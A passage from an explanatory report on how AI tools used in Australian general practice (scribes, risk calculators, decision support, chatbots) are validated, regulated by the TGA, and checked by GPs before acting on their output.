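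- NSW Health's *Using Lumos to estimate 5-year risk of cardiovascular disease* (2026) reports new equations developed from the linked records of 680 practices in New South Wales, and says they classify patients better than AusCVDRisk.
- *Integration of lipidomic and polygenic risk scores* (2026) calculated AusCVDRisk in five Australian research cohorts, although the researchers had to treat every participant as free of atrial fibrillation, one of the equation's risk factors.

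Lazarevic et al. and NSW Health both state that nobody has validated the national equation in Australians. That now seems a little too strong, since a comparison like the one in New South Wales would ordinarily involve running both equations on the same Australian patients and checking the outcomes. However, equations fitted to NSW practices have an advantage when researchers test them in NSW practices. The data also exclude Aboriginal Medical Services and cannot identify Aboriginal patients. The national equation still needs a full, independent test, preferably one that can measure how well it works for the people it may serve worst. In the meantime, GPs are right to prefer it to Framingham, because New Zealand's primary care patients are much more like Australia's than a mostly white American cohort from decades ago.

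### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the software processes data from real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them never see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The risk is low because nobody's care changes, and the tool is tested on live data instead of a prepared research dataset.

Running a model silently on new patients can reveal failures that tests on the original data missed, as Kwong and colleagues found at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model read kidney ultrasounds of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and predicted which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. When they ran it silently on new patients at the same hospital between August and December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50 because the model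 was labelling every kidney as obstructed. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, which would look impressive if reported alone, but its specificity was zero.

The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, which still looked different after the same preparation steps. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had also suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. After the team retrained the model with the new cases added, it reached an AUC of 0.91 in a second silent trial.

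At the chosen cut-off, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. In the second trial, 75 of the 711 kidneys were obstructed, which implies that only about one flag in five was correct. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to miss a damaged kidney, but it can't be worked out from the AUC of 0.91 alone.

Silent running can also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their original patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside medical records, gives the example of developers who exclude people based on facts that emerge only later. Suppose a team builds a chest pain tool and leaves out everyone who was eventually found to have a rare condition. The tool can't identify those people on the day of the consultation, so it will score them too.

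Silent trials have no agreed standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review, led by the university's own researchers, that found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about clinical AI. A three-month silent trial could therefore be rigorous or weak, so a buyer should ask how many patients had the condition and how the team established the right answer.

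A silent trial also cannot show what doctors will do with the tool's output, because they don't see it. The trial needs a plan for cases where the tool correctly flags a cancer that the GP has missed.

### Clinicians using the tool, and trials with patients

An accurate tool can still change nothing if doctors ignore it or would have made the same decision without it. It can also make decisions worse if doctors follow it when it is wrong. Researchers therefore study the doctor and the software together.

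In a reader study, doctors assess a set of cases, often with and without the tool, so that any difference can be attributed to the software. In *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024) ran a reader study in which 25 primary care doctors assessed melanoma cases. They also ran simulations in which 15 doctors used the tool with a simulated patient and then discussed it in interviews. The paper's listed affiliations include a company, AI Medical Technology, so independent confirmation would be useful. Simulations also differ from ordinary practice because the doctors know they are being watched and have no other patients waiting.

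Real practices are harder to study. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, piloted a skin cancer app in three Dutch practices between November 2021 and June 2022 to find out whether, and under what conditions, a larger study was feasible. A pilot of that size can reveal problems with consent, photographs and workflow, but is far too small to show whether GPs catch melanomas earlier.

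A randomised trial provides the most convincing evidence of benefit. Researchers randomly assign patients, doctors or whole practices to use the tool or not, then compare outcomes. Assigning whole practices is often sensible in primary care, because a GP who learns from the tool may apply that knowledge to patients in the comparison group. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should start from the desired patient outcome and work backwards, but acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive.

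*DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper alternative for tools that alert the doctor only above a certain risk threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same, except that only those above it trigger an alert. If outcomes change sharply at the threshold, the alert is probably the cause. This design needs good records and many patients near the threshold, and it does not measure the alert's effect on patients far from it.

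Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates the technology's benefits, because disappointing trials are less likely to be published and the main measure can be something other than better health, such as the number of abnormalities found. The trials were also concentrated on medical imaging, particularly in gastroenterology and radiology, which is very different from a GP's work. *AI Implementation in Hospitals*, a review by Magrabi, Bates and colleagues (2024) commissioned by the Commission on Safety and Quality, has the same limitation for GPs, because its 75 studies of AI in use come from acute care.

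Most products have no trial. HealthDay (2026) reported a University of Toronto analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the American regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. The researchers relied on American databases of devices, trials and publications, so they may have missed some studies, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

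Products that do similar jobs can have very different evidence behind them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) compared software that analyses images of the eye. It found a randomised trial, external validation in several countries and post-release evidence for LumineticsCore, but only retrospective studies and no external validation for OphtAI. A practice can ask for this information about any tool and understand the answer without a statistician.

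Even an excellent trial measures only the average effect of one version of a tool in the places that took part, and the vendor may be selling a different version by the time a journal publishes the results.

### Monitoring for drift

A tool that passed every earlier test can still get worse. Kwong and colleagues suggest looking for changes in how staff define and collect data, in the patients or the setting, and in clinical practice itself. A suburban clinic might switch pathology providers, a new housing estate might bring in hundreds of young families, or a guideline might change who gets a test. The cause can also be a technical detail that nobody thought to mention, as with the PNG files in Toronto.

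Drift is slower in cardiovascular risk prediction. As treatment improves and fewer people smoke, an old equation comes to predict more events than occur. Lazarevic and colleagues found that the 2023 equations gave risks about a third lower, on average, than the Framingham equation did in the same patients. They also note that the two sets of Australian guidelines came 11 years apart, and that the current equations do not yet account for some newer drugs.

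Drift is difficult to measure when the tool influences care. If a calculator correctly identifies a man at high risk of a heart attack and his GP treats him, he may never have one. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the data. Anyone monitoring the calculator would have to allow for treatment before concluding that its predictions were too high.

For faster measures, Scott and colleagues suggest statistical process control, a manufacturing method for setting limits around normal variation and investigating results outside them. Suppose doctors usually correct a medicine in 10 of every 100 scribe notes. In a monthly sample of 100 notes, chance alone would rarely push the count above 19 or below 1. A count of 22 would therefore be a reason to call the vendor, and a count of zero would be a reason to talk to the doctors, who may have stopped reading the notes.

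*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of oversight after deployment, found many proposals for reporting channels and for retiring failed models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and withdraw tools in practice.

### Why generative AI is harder to validate

A tool that labels a lesion as suspicious or not can be right or wrong in only a few ways, but an AI scribe's note might contain 40 statements, of which 39 are correct and one is dangerous. Before testing begins, evaluators have to decide what counts as an error, how to grade its seriousness and whether an omission counts as much as a fabrication. Two careful teams could choose differently and publish very different error rates for the same product.

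Comparing AI with people does not remove this problem. Scott and colleagues cite research in which generative AI wrote more accurate discharge summaries than junior doctors in 90% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the AI summaries contained a serious mistake, or how bad the remaining 10% were, and a GP who receives the summary needs to know both.

Testing is also harder because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary. If a chatbot omits a vital warning on one attempt in five, a tester who asks the question once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Asking five times cuts that to about 33%, and ten times to about 11%. An average score can also hide whether the errors are consistent. One chatbot might always fail the same 5 questions out of 100, while another fails 10 of them half the time. Both average 95%, but the first is easier to use safely because testers can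 find the 5 questions and warn users about them.

Exam scores are weaker evidence still. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and has an agreed answer. In the consultation about perindopril, the hard part was noticing that the patient had stopped taking it, which she mentioned in passing. The GP typed "blood pressure 158/94 on perindopril, what next?", which didn't mention a cough, so even a chatbot that could explain perfectly why this kind of drug causes one might not have done so. A useful test would use questions as busy GPs type them, with information missing, and check whether the reply includes a request for it.

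For high-risk generative tools that support diagnosis or treatment, Scott and colleagues describe an approach to updates in which the developer freezes the model, researchers evaluate it in trials based in ordinary care, and any substantial change triggers a new evaluation. Observational studies could be enough for lower-risk documentation tools. They also note that the American regulator asks developers for an advance protocol for making and validating changes. These are sensible ideas, but a frozen model soon falls behind newer ones, and a vendor under commercial pressure will want to release the better version. Published evaluations of generative AI therefore go out of date quickly. The current product may be much better than the one studied, but it may also have a new fault.

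A recent test of the exact product and task is more useful to a practice than a well-known benchmark. The test report should state the product version, the test date and how many times the testers repeated each question.

### What a small practice can test for itself

For some tools, a practice has to rely on published evidence because it sees too few cases or would wait too long for outcomes. To estimate a skin tool's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, a practice would need roughly 35 confirmed melanomas. If 1% of the patients checked have a melanoma, that means checking about 3,500 patients and getting a reliable diagnosis for each, including those the tool cleared. Testing a five-year risk equation would take at least five years. A practice can still count how many of these tools' alarms turn out to be correct.

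Scribes are easier to test because they produce many outputs and a person can check each one within minutes. A GP and a practice manager could select 60 notes at random, compare the unedited drafts with recordings of the consultations, and count serious errors. They should define "serious" beforehand, for example as any mistake in a medicine, dose, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up plan. They need the recordings because a doctor who relies on memory will miss errors in details she has forgotten. If the vendor deletes recordings or patients have not agreed to this use of them, staff can act out consultations from a script.

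Suppose they find no serious errors in the 60 notes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 5%, a sample of 60 notes would contain no errors about once in 20 audits, so the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 5%. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes checked gives a good estimate of this limit.

| Notes checked, with no serious error | True rate could still be about | Possible serious errors a day, at 85 drafts |
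|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 8 or 9 |
| 60 | 5% | 4 |
| 300 | 1% | Just under 1 |

The last column assumes a practice with five doctors who each use a scribe for 17 drafts a day, like the GP described earlier. Even if an audit finds no serious errors in 300 notes, the practice could still be producing almost one draft with a serious error every day. An audit this size can rule out a bad scribe, but GPs still have to read each note before signing it to catch those errors.

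The shortcut also depends on a fair sample. Sixty notes from one softly spoken doctor's Tuesday clinics are weak evidence of how the tool performs for a colleague who talks quickly, or in consultations with an interpreter. The practice should include the consultations most likely to produce errors, and report them separately so they don't distort the overall rate. At three minutes a note, checking 60 notes takes three hours and checking 300 takes 15 hours. Ten practices that use the same version and the same definition of a serious error could check 30 notes each and pool the results.

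Staff can also reuse scripts. A practice might keep ten short scenes that contain known traps, such as a drug the patient has stopped, a dose that changed last week, a symptom she denies, or a daughter who describes her own illness. After each software update, someone plays the scenes again and compares the drafts with the earlier ones. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to ask each of 20 real clinical questions several times and compare the responses with answers the doctors have agreed on. For decision support, it is to run a few imaginary patients through a test copy of the clinical software, including one with a recorded reaction to the drug the tool would normally suggest. Ten scenes won't give a reliable error rate, but they can show within an hour that an update has broken something.

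## Who tests AI tools before they reach an Australian practice?

The company that makes an AI tool does most of the testing before a practice can buy it. The product's legal status determines whether anyone outside the company must review the results. An independent assessor must examine the evidence for some medical devices, while makers of other devices assess their own evidence. Many scribes and chatbots fall outside the device rules. Legal status depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for, which does not always reflect how much harm a mistake could do.

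### How intended purpose decides a product's status

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict or treat a disease, injury or disability. In the TGA slides *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) calls this intended purpose "critical". The same test applies whatever technology the software uses, whether hand-coded rules or a large language model.

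To decide whether a product is a medical device, the TGA considers its label, instructions, website and advertising, and how a reasonable user would use it given its design. In the TGA's example, a scribe that only summarises consultations is not normally a device, but it becomes one if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not change the status of software that suggests diagnoses.

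Companies can supply both exempt and excluded software without an ARTG entry. Exempt software is still a regulated device whose maker must meet safety and performance rules, while excluded software is completely outside the TGA's device rules. The exclusions date from 2021 and cover 15 types of software. TGA (2024) lists digital mental health tools, laboratory information systems and software that digitises published clinical rules, among others. A calculator that only reproduces a published risk equation may therefore be excluded, even though GPs use such calculators to decide who should take a drug for decades. Vendors can also misjudge whether their software is excluded. Harradine reports that only a few mental health tools meet all the criteria for exclusion, although people in the sector still believe that all of them do.

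Exemption matters more to most GPs, because it covers some clinical decision support. In its scribe guidance, the TGA gives these conditions:

- The software's only purpose is to give a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It must not replace the professional's clinical judgement.
- It cannot analyse information that came from another medical device.
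- It must show how it generated the recommendation.
- The maker must notify the TGA and be able to show that the product meets the safety and performance rules.

The condition about clinical judgement makes the exemption depend on clinician review. Software can presumably be left out of the ARTG because a clinician will weigh each recommendation before acting on it. If a busy GP accepts every recommendation without weighing it, the product stays exempt even though that review isn't happening.

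The condition about other devices is harder to apply. It seems meant to exclude from the exemption software that interprets a scan or a test to produce a new diagnostic result, which will probably need an ARTG entry according to older TGA guidance. Read literally, it would also exclude the tool that suggested a second drug for the woman who had stopped perindopril, because her reading of 158/94 came from a blood pressure monitor. The TGA probably doesn't intend that, since its older guidance described typical exempt software as analysing medical records to produce alerts and reminders, and medical records contain many readings and test results.

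That guidance also says that software "specifying a diagnosis or treatment" will probably need an entry, whereas the current scribe guidance allows exempt software to make recommendations about both. The two are consistent if specifying means giving the doctor an answer and recommending means offering an option, though in a pop-up window the difference could be only a couple of words.

The TGA has announced no change to the exemption. Tracey Duffy, head of its product quality division, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency planned no new regulations or legislation, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). But Harradine lists a systematic review of decision support "notified as exempt" among the TGA's upcoming work. Until that review happens, a GP told that a product is exempt is mostly relying on the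 vendor's reading of the rules.

### What a maker has to prove

Every maker of a medical device, exempt or not, must hold evidence that the device meets the Essential Principles, the legal requirements for safety and performance. According to *Healthcare software* (Williams, Teague and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of TGA guidance from February 2026, the maker of an AI device needs records of how it designed, trained and validated the model, where the data came from, whom the data represents, and how it manages bias and drift. It also needs clinical evidence. The sponsor, the company that supplies the device in Australia, must hold this material or have a written agreement to obtain it.

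The Essential Principles do not set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum error rate. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for validating adaptive models, which change after release. It also says that developers decide case by case which datasets are good enough. Two makers of similar tools could therefore both comply with very different evidence.

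Software is classed by risk from Class I to Class III, and higher classes require more evidence and closer assessment. The class depends on how serious the condition is and whether the user is a clinician or a consumer. Makers of ordinary Class I devices certify themselves. More than 85% of devices that need outside certification enter Australia on foreign certificates, so the assessor is usually overseas. Relying on foreign certificates saves time and money, but an overseas assessor has little reason to check how a tool performs in an Australian clinic.

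The TGA classes software that predicts disease as low risk, so no independent party has to assess it before a practice uses it. Yet the TGA has reported that doctors increasingly use such predictions to decide whether to treat a patient. Suppose one product examines a photograph of a mole for melanoma, while another estimates a patient's chance of developing melanoma and advises who should have a skin check. A mistake by either could delay a diagnosis, but only the first is likely to need outside assessment. Some people the TGA consulted thought the rule might no longer be appropriate, but the agency decided not to change it until it knows more about these tools and other countries consider a similar change.

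An ARTG entry therefore shows that a product can legally be supplied for a stated purpose, but it doesn't show whether patients in general practice do better when their GP uses it, or what share of its alerts will be correct there. According to Harradine's slides, software developers have done less thorough clinical testing than makers of physical devices, and journals contain less information on whether software works.

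The ARTG is also hard to use. Its entries often lack the trade names, exact intended purpose and training data details that people told the TGA they wanted. In 2025 the TGA began publishing a list of the AI devices in the ARTG, which at least shows whether a listed product uses AI.

### Where the line runs through a scribe

AI scribes are hard to classify because one product can have functions that are medical devices and others that are not. The TGA treats recording, transcribing, summarising and drafting letters as administrative, provided the software adds no clinical content of its own. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis, an investigation or a treatment is likely to be a device. The table applies this distinction to outputs a scribe might produce after the perindopril consultation.

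| What the scribe produces | Medical device function? |
|---|---|
| A note that the patient stopped perindopril because it made her cough | No |
| A draft medicines list for the GP to confirm | No |
| The code for hypertension, after the GP says the word | No |
| A reminder that the allergy field is empty | No |
| A code for kidney disease, which the scribe inferred from an old blood test | Probably |
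| A suggestion to try another type of blood pressure drug, which the GP never mentioned | Yes, though it might be exempt |
| A kidney function test that the software orders by itself | Yes |

Summaries are harder to classify than the table suggests, because every summary involves choosing what to leave out. A useful letter to a cardiologist mentions the cough but not a sprained ankle from 2019. The TGA gives an example of a letter-drafting scribe that is not a device, and specifies that the software does not decide what is relevant in the patient's record. Elsewhere in the guidance, the TGA treats selection as a device function only when its purpose is to generate suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. A vendor whose software selects past illnesses for a letter would want to rely on the second passage, because the first suggests the software might be a device.

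The line also has little to do with how much harm an error could cause. A scribe that wrongly writes "takes perindopril daily" in a draft medicines list is performing an administrative function, so its maker needs no evidence of accuracy under the device rules. If another scribe correctly suggests that a patient's cough might be a side effect of the drug, its maker needs either an ARTG entry or an exemption. The reason for the distinction is that a GP can check a list against her memory more easily than she can check a suggestion, but this only helps if she reads the list.

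### How an update can change a scribe's status

If an update gives a scribe a function with a therapeutic purpose, the developer must remove the function, confirm that it qualifies for the exemption, or stop supplying the product until it is in the ARTG. Williams and colleagues explain that a new function may also turn a product already in the ARTG into a different kind of device, which would require a change to its entry or a new entry.

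These rules rely on developers to notice when their software has become a medical device, and developers have commercial reasons to keep adding features. Yu Liu, the chief technology officer of Heidi, described one plan in Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*. A doctor would tell the software to check a journal article for a dose and, if the dose was fine, to enter the medicine in the prescribing program for her to confirm. Under the TGA's guidance, a scribe can retrieve a reference article without becoming a medical device, but it probably becomes one once it applies the article to a particular patient's treatment, even though the doctor makes the final decision.

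Generative tools make the problem worse, because their behaviour can shift without anyone adding a feature. The TGA built its approach around locked models, which stay the same after assessment, and it concedes that nobody has yet tested the framework on devices that keep changing. The TGA requires makers to report significant changes, but developers have asked it to explain what counts as significant. Regulators in several countries are working on a partial solution, which is to approve planned changes in advance, much like the protocol that the American regulator asks for.

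### What the TGA found when it looked at scribes

The TGA's concern began with what users and developers told it. Its July 2025 report drew on 53 formal submissions and on workshops with 305 participants. Besides the reports of unrequested diagnoses, the agency heard that some users checked outputs less rigorously after a short trial period. People also used AI products for tasks that nobody had validated them for. Some developers argued that healthcare providers should validate the outputs themselves, but withheld the information about training and testing that providers would need to do so.

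These accounts show that such problems occur, but the report contains no count of them. The TGA recommended a review of scribes to find out what they do.

In August 2025 the TGA published its first guidance on scribes, which placed a product outside the rules if it transcribed and translated a conversation "without performing analysis or interpretation", as quoted in GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. This left the status of summaries unclear, because it is hard to summarise a conversation without interpreting it. The current version lists summaries as administrative, which resolves most of that doubt in the vendors' favour. It is also more explicit about newer features, including chatbots, "insights" and agents that place orders without a clinician's approval.

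For the review, the TGA sent a voluntary survey to about 100 suppliers and received 40 responses, Information Age reported. It then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight likely had device functions, two did not, and two needed further investigation. This sample is a fair guide to what GPs are likely to be using, but it provides little information about the other suppliers, most of whom never replied.

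In *Digital Scribes*, the form it sent to suppliers, the TGA said it aimed to understand what the products do and how the law applies to them. That aim doesn't include measuring how often they record the wrong dose. A GP who uses one of the two scribes judged unlikely to be medical devices has learned about its legal status, but not how accurate it is.

The agency did find some faults relevant to safety. Duffy said suppliers lacked controls for foreseeable risks, collected too little feedback on how their products performed in use, and had added AI that influenced clinicians' decisions. According to the published outcome, users may also struggle to see how a scribe arrived at a recommendation, which makes its reliability hard to judge.

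Duffy announced that the TGA was moving to compliance action against companies that supply a scribe as a medical device without approval, and that some action could come within 12 months. The TGA's powers range from education and warning letters to civil penalties and criminal prosecution, and Harradine's slides indicate that it will start with the milder measures. For a practice, the most likely consequence is that the scribe loses a feature. A GP who relies on her scribe's list of suggested tests should have another way to remember them.

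### Should every scribe be a medical device?

Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, wants the TGA to register AI scribes as medical devices and take action against vendors that don't comply. It also wants the government's AI Safety Institute to test scribes for bias across accents, languages, genders and cultures, and to publish a list of approved tools.

newsGP reported during the TGA's review that federal health department officials were also concerned about how little oversight scribes receive. For products that don't meet the definition of a medical device, the department's options included "clinician and consumer capability and literacy uplift", or teaching people to use them well. Training would help GPs review a scribe's output, but it would not show them how often the scribe mistranscribes patients with a Vietnamese accent.

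Vendors mostly welcomed the TGA's review but did not want it to stifle innovation, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*. The clinical software company Best Practice argued that a scribe presents options and leaves the decision to the doctor. In 2025, Heidi and Akuru, the company behind i-scribe, said their scribes were not medical devices. Akuru's medical director, Dr Emily Powell, told Information Age that "some solutions do cross that line" and supported action against them.

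The Best Practice argument is a good reason to regulate a scribe less strictly than software that acts alone, but a weaker reason to leave it unregulated, because the TGA defines software that offers a doctor possible diagnoses as a medical device whoever makes the final choice. In its 2025 report, the TGA also criticised some developers' belief that having a human in the loop removes any meaningful risk.

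Registration might still disappoint its supporters, because a scribe that only summarises could end up in Class I. Its maker would then certify it, and practices would have an ARTG entry but no independent test. Small vendors would bear most of the cost. Testing scribes on different accents and languages and publishing the results, as has been proposed, would give practices much more useful information, and the government could do it without changing any product's legal status.

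Britain offers some support for a narrower approach. On 29 July 2026, its device regulator, the MHRA (2026), confirmed that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment, or place orders without review, are still devices. The regulator's chief executive said the clarification would speed up the use of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients. It also makes an earlier comparison with Britain out of date. In July 2025, an NHS notice in effect classified scribes as medical devices, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*, and Australian commentators wondered whether the TGA would follow.

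The British and Australian rules are therefore now very similar. They differ mainly in who takes responsibility for tools the rules don't cover. NHS England has issued guidance for organisations adopting scribes, and NHS boards are expected to make sure that oversight, training and purchasing are adequate, and to notice when a tool's functions change. In a small Australian practice, the owner and the practice manager are responsible for this work.

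In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis of its recommendations. The Australian exemption is similar, but exempt software is still a device and its maker must still hold evidence.

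Faster approval in Australia would depend on better monitoring. Duffy said the TGA could not yet relax its requirements for AI products because there was no adequate way to send developers results from clinics and confirm that a tool was working as intended. That condition is reasonable, but meeting it will be slow if practices collect little data on their AI scribes' mistakes.

### What this leaves to the practice

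The tools that GPs use most often tend to arrive with the least outside scrutiny.

| Tool | Must someone outside the company assess it before supply? |
|---|---|
| Software that reads images to diagnose a serious condition | Generally yes |
| Software that predicts disease | Generally no, because it is classed as low risk |
| Decision support that meets the exemption | No, though the maker must hold evidence and notify the TGA |
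| Scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments | Depends on its risk class, unless it is exempt |
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarises | No |
| General chatbot with no stated medical purpose | No |

The TGA is planning to review chatbots that perform the functions of a medical device, and wants those functions either removed or included in the ARTG. Harradine's slides also illustrate why a developer's own tests may not be enough. In one study they cite, language models working alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models found a relevant condition in less than 35% of scenarios. Those results concern chatbots that patients might consult, and a GP would probably do better, but a developer that tests only the model would miss problems that arise when people use it.

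A practice can establish a tool's regulatory status with a short email asking the vendor which functions are medical devices and whether each of these is in the ARTG or exempt. If the vendor names an ARTG entry, the practice manager can look it up under the manufacturer's name given in the instructions for use, and check that the stated purpose matches how the GPs plan to use the tool. If the vendor claims an exemption, the manager can ask for a copy of the notification to the TGA. It is worth repeating the questions when an update adds a feature, and reporting the product to the TGA if the answers don't match what the software does.

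If the vendor replies that its scribe is not a device, it may be right, but the practice should still ask who has tested the scribe's accuracy. Larger buyers may be able to help. MacAndrew (2026), in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*, reported in November that Canberra Health Services had chosen a scribe called MedTalk AI over rival products for use in primary care and other services. The product reportedly does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, which would place it outside the device rules. A practice considering the same scribe could ask the health service what it measured before choosing it, and whether the version on offer is the one it tried. Without those answers, the practice's own audit of 60 notes may be the only independent test the scribe has had.

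## How does a GP check an AI output before acting on it?

A GP checks an AI output by comparing it with something the software did not produce. She checks a scribe's note against her memory of the consultation, and a recommendation against her own provisional view, the patient's record and a guideline. She checks a chatbot's answer against the source it cites, and an image result against the image or the patient. Judging whether the output sounds right is a much weaker test, because the mistakes in generative tools' output read as fluently as the rest of it.

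### Checking a scribe's note

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario Ambient scribe* (2025) and a legal commentary on Mondaq both advise checking the AI-drafted note promptly. A GP who leaves 17 drafts until the evening has to remember her first patient after seeing 16 others.

The Commission asks clinicians to look for hallucinations, over-summarised passages, missing information and bias. More specific advice comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a preprint that put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes between June and August 2026. The errors they found suggest where a GP should read most slowly:

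- Medicines, doses and allergies. One draft halved a paracetamol dose. Another turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy.
- Symptoms the patient reported or denied. A patient with inflamed knees became one who denied any swelling or redness.
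- Examination findings. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.
- Tests and treatments. An ECG (a heart tracing) that reception still had to book became one done that day, and a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions.
- The diagnosis. One product repeatedly left out what the doctor had told the patient was wrong, though it kept the advice that followed from it.

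After reading the draft, the GP has to consider what is missing. Scott and colleagues note that generative AI does not yet capture nonverbal cues. A wince, or an examination done in silence, will appear in the record only if she describes it aloud or types it in.

GPs need to read AI summaries of some consultations more slowly. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) found in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* that each product wrote summaries of similar length whether the consultation lasted about five minutes or eleven, so summaries of long consultations may leave out more detail. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of 141 British GPs who use scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex history.

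### One consultation from draft to record

In another invented consultation, a 46-year-old man has had low back pain since he moved a fridge two weeks ago. When the GP asks about warning signs, he reports no numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine. She tests his leg strength and reflexes without commenting, and both are normal. She suggests paracetamol and walking, asks him to come back in two weeks, and tells him to go straight to an emergency department if he notices numbness or bladder trouble. Nobody mentions a scan. While putting his shoes back on, he says he has been taking his wife's ibuprofen.

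| What the draft contains | What happened | What the GP does |
|---|---|---|
| "Numbness around the groin" | He said he had none | Restores the "no" |
| "MRI lumbar spine arranged" | Nobody discussed a scan | Deletes the line and checks that the software has not created a request |
| No examination findings | She examined him in silence | Adds the normal findings |
| "Review in two weeks" | She also told him when to seek emergency care | Adds that advice |
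| Nothing about ibuprofen | He mentioned it on his way out | Nothing, because she has forgotten it |

The lost negation is the most dangerous error. Groin numbness with back pain can mean that something is pressing on the nerves that control the bladder, which is an emergency. She catches the error because it conflicts with the rest of the note. If he had been numb, she would have sent him to hospital. The invented MRI is less urgent, but the next doctor could waste time looking for the result or assume that somebody had seen it and found it normal.

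The saved note contains the GP's four corrections and a label showing that AI helped to write it. If the scribe has also drafted a letter or patient handout, she needs to fix that separately, since changes to the note may not carry over. She then adds a line to the practice's log: "Scribe reversed a denial of groin numbness and added an MRI. Corrected before saving." The Commission asks clinicians to keep observations like this for discussion. A reversed warning sign is also worth reporting as a near miss, unlike a minor error such as a misspelt street name.

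The patient's ibuprofen use stays out of the record, so if he comes back with high blood pressure or stomach pain, a colleague won't know he has been taking a drug that can cause either.

### Checking a recommendation

Decision support advises the GP on what to do next, so her memory of the conversation isn't enough to check that advice. She should first decide what she would do without the software, even if that is only "probably a urine infection, needs an antibiotic". She can then look for reasons the advice might be wrong for this patient.

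For example, the software might suggest trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for urine infections, for a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. The two drugs together can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. A specialist prescribes the methotrexate, and the practice's only record of it is a scanned letter that the software cannot read. The GP finds the letter, checks the current guideline for an alternative, and records why she rejected the suggestion.

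In this case the recommendation was reasonable for the data the software had. The GP therefore has to check the inputs as well as the advice: whether the medicines list is complete, whether the kidney test is recent, and whether the weight was recorded this year or in 2019. She should do this even when the software's advice matches her own judgement, because both may be based on the same incomplete list.

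### Checking a chatbot's answer

The GP needs to open the source a chatbot cites and check that it exists and supports the claim. A real guideline may discuss the drug without recommending the dose in the chatbot's answer, or may recommend that dose only for hospital patients. She should also check the source's date and country. An American source may give a kidney-function threshold in milligrams per decilitre, while Australian laboratories report micromoles per litre.

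If the chatbot cites nothing, or the link doesn't work, the GP should look the answer up elsewhere before using it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count as a check, because both answers come from the same system. AGPAL's *Artificial intelligence in general practice* summarises the RACGP's advice that chatbot content should never be the sole basis for a clinical decision, and that nobody should enter sensitive patient data into a chatbot.

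This check is quick when the question is narrow and the source is short. A GP who asks an AI tool for the maximum dose of a drug can confirm the answer in the product information within a minute. If she asks for the best treatment for a frail patient with five conditions, she may have to read several guidelines and still make the decision herself.

### Checking an image result

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario Interpretation of medical images* (2025) tells clinicians to confirm that they are using the tool on the patients and body parts it was designed for, to review every output, and to correct the final report where necessary. A GP can do all of this for a photograph of a mole. She examines the mole herself, preferably before looking at the software's score, and checks that the photograph shows the spot the patient is worried about. If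 the score is low but the mole has changed over three months, she still has a reason to refer the patient or take a biopsy.

Most GPs cannot reread a CT scan in this way. A GP can check that the radiologist's report has the right name and side of the body and answers her question, then compare it with the patient in front of her. A report of "no fracture" doesn't rule one out if the patient still can't put weight on the leg. She should examine him again and phone the radiologist, who can look at the images with that information. These checks can catch mistakes made by either software or a person.

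### How often scribes make mistakes

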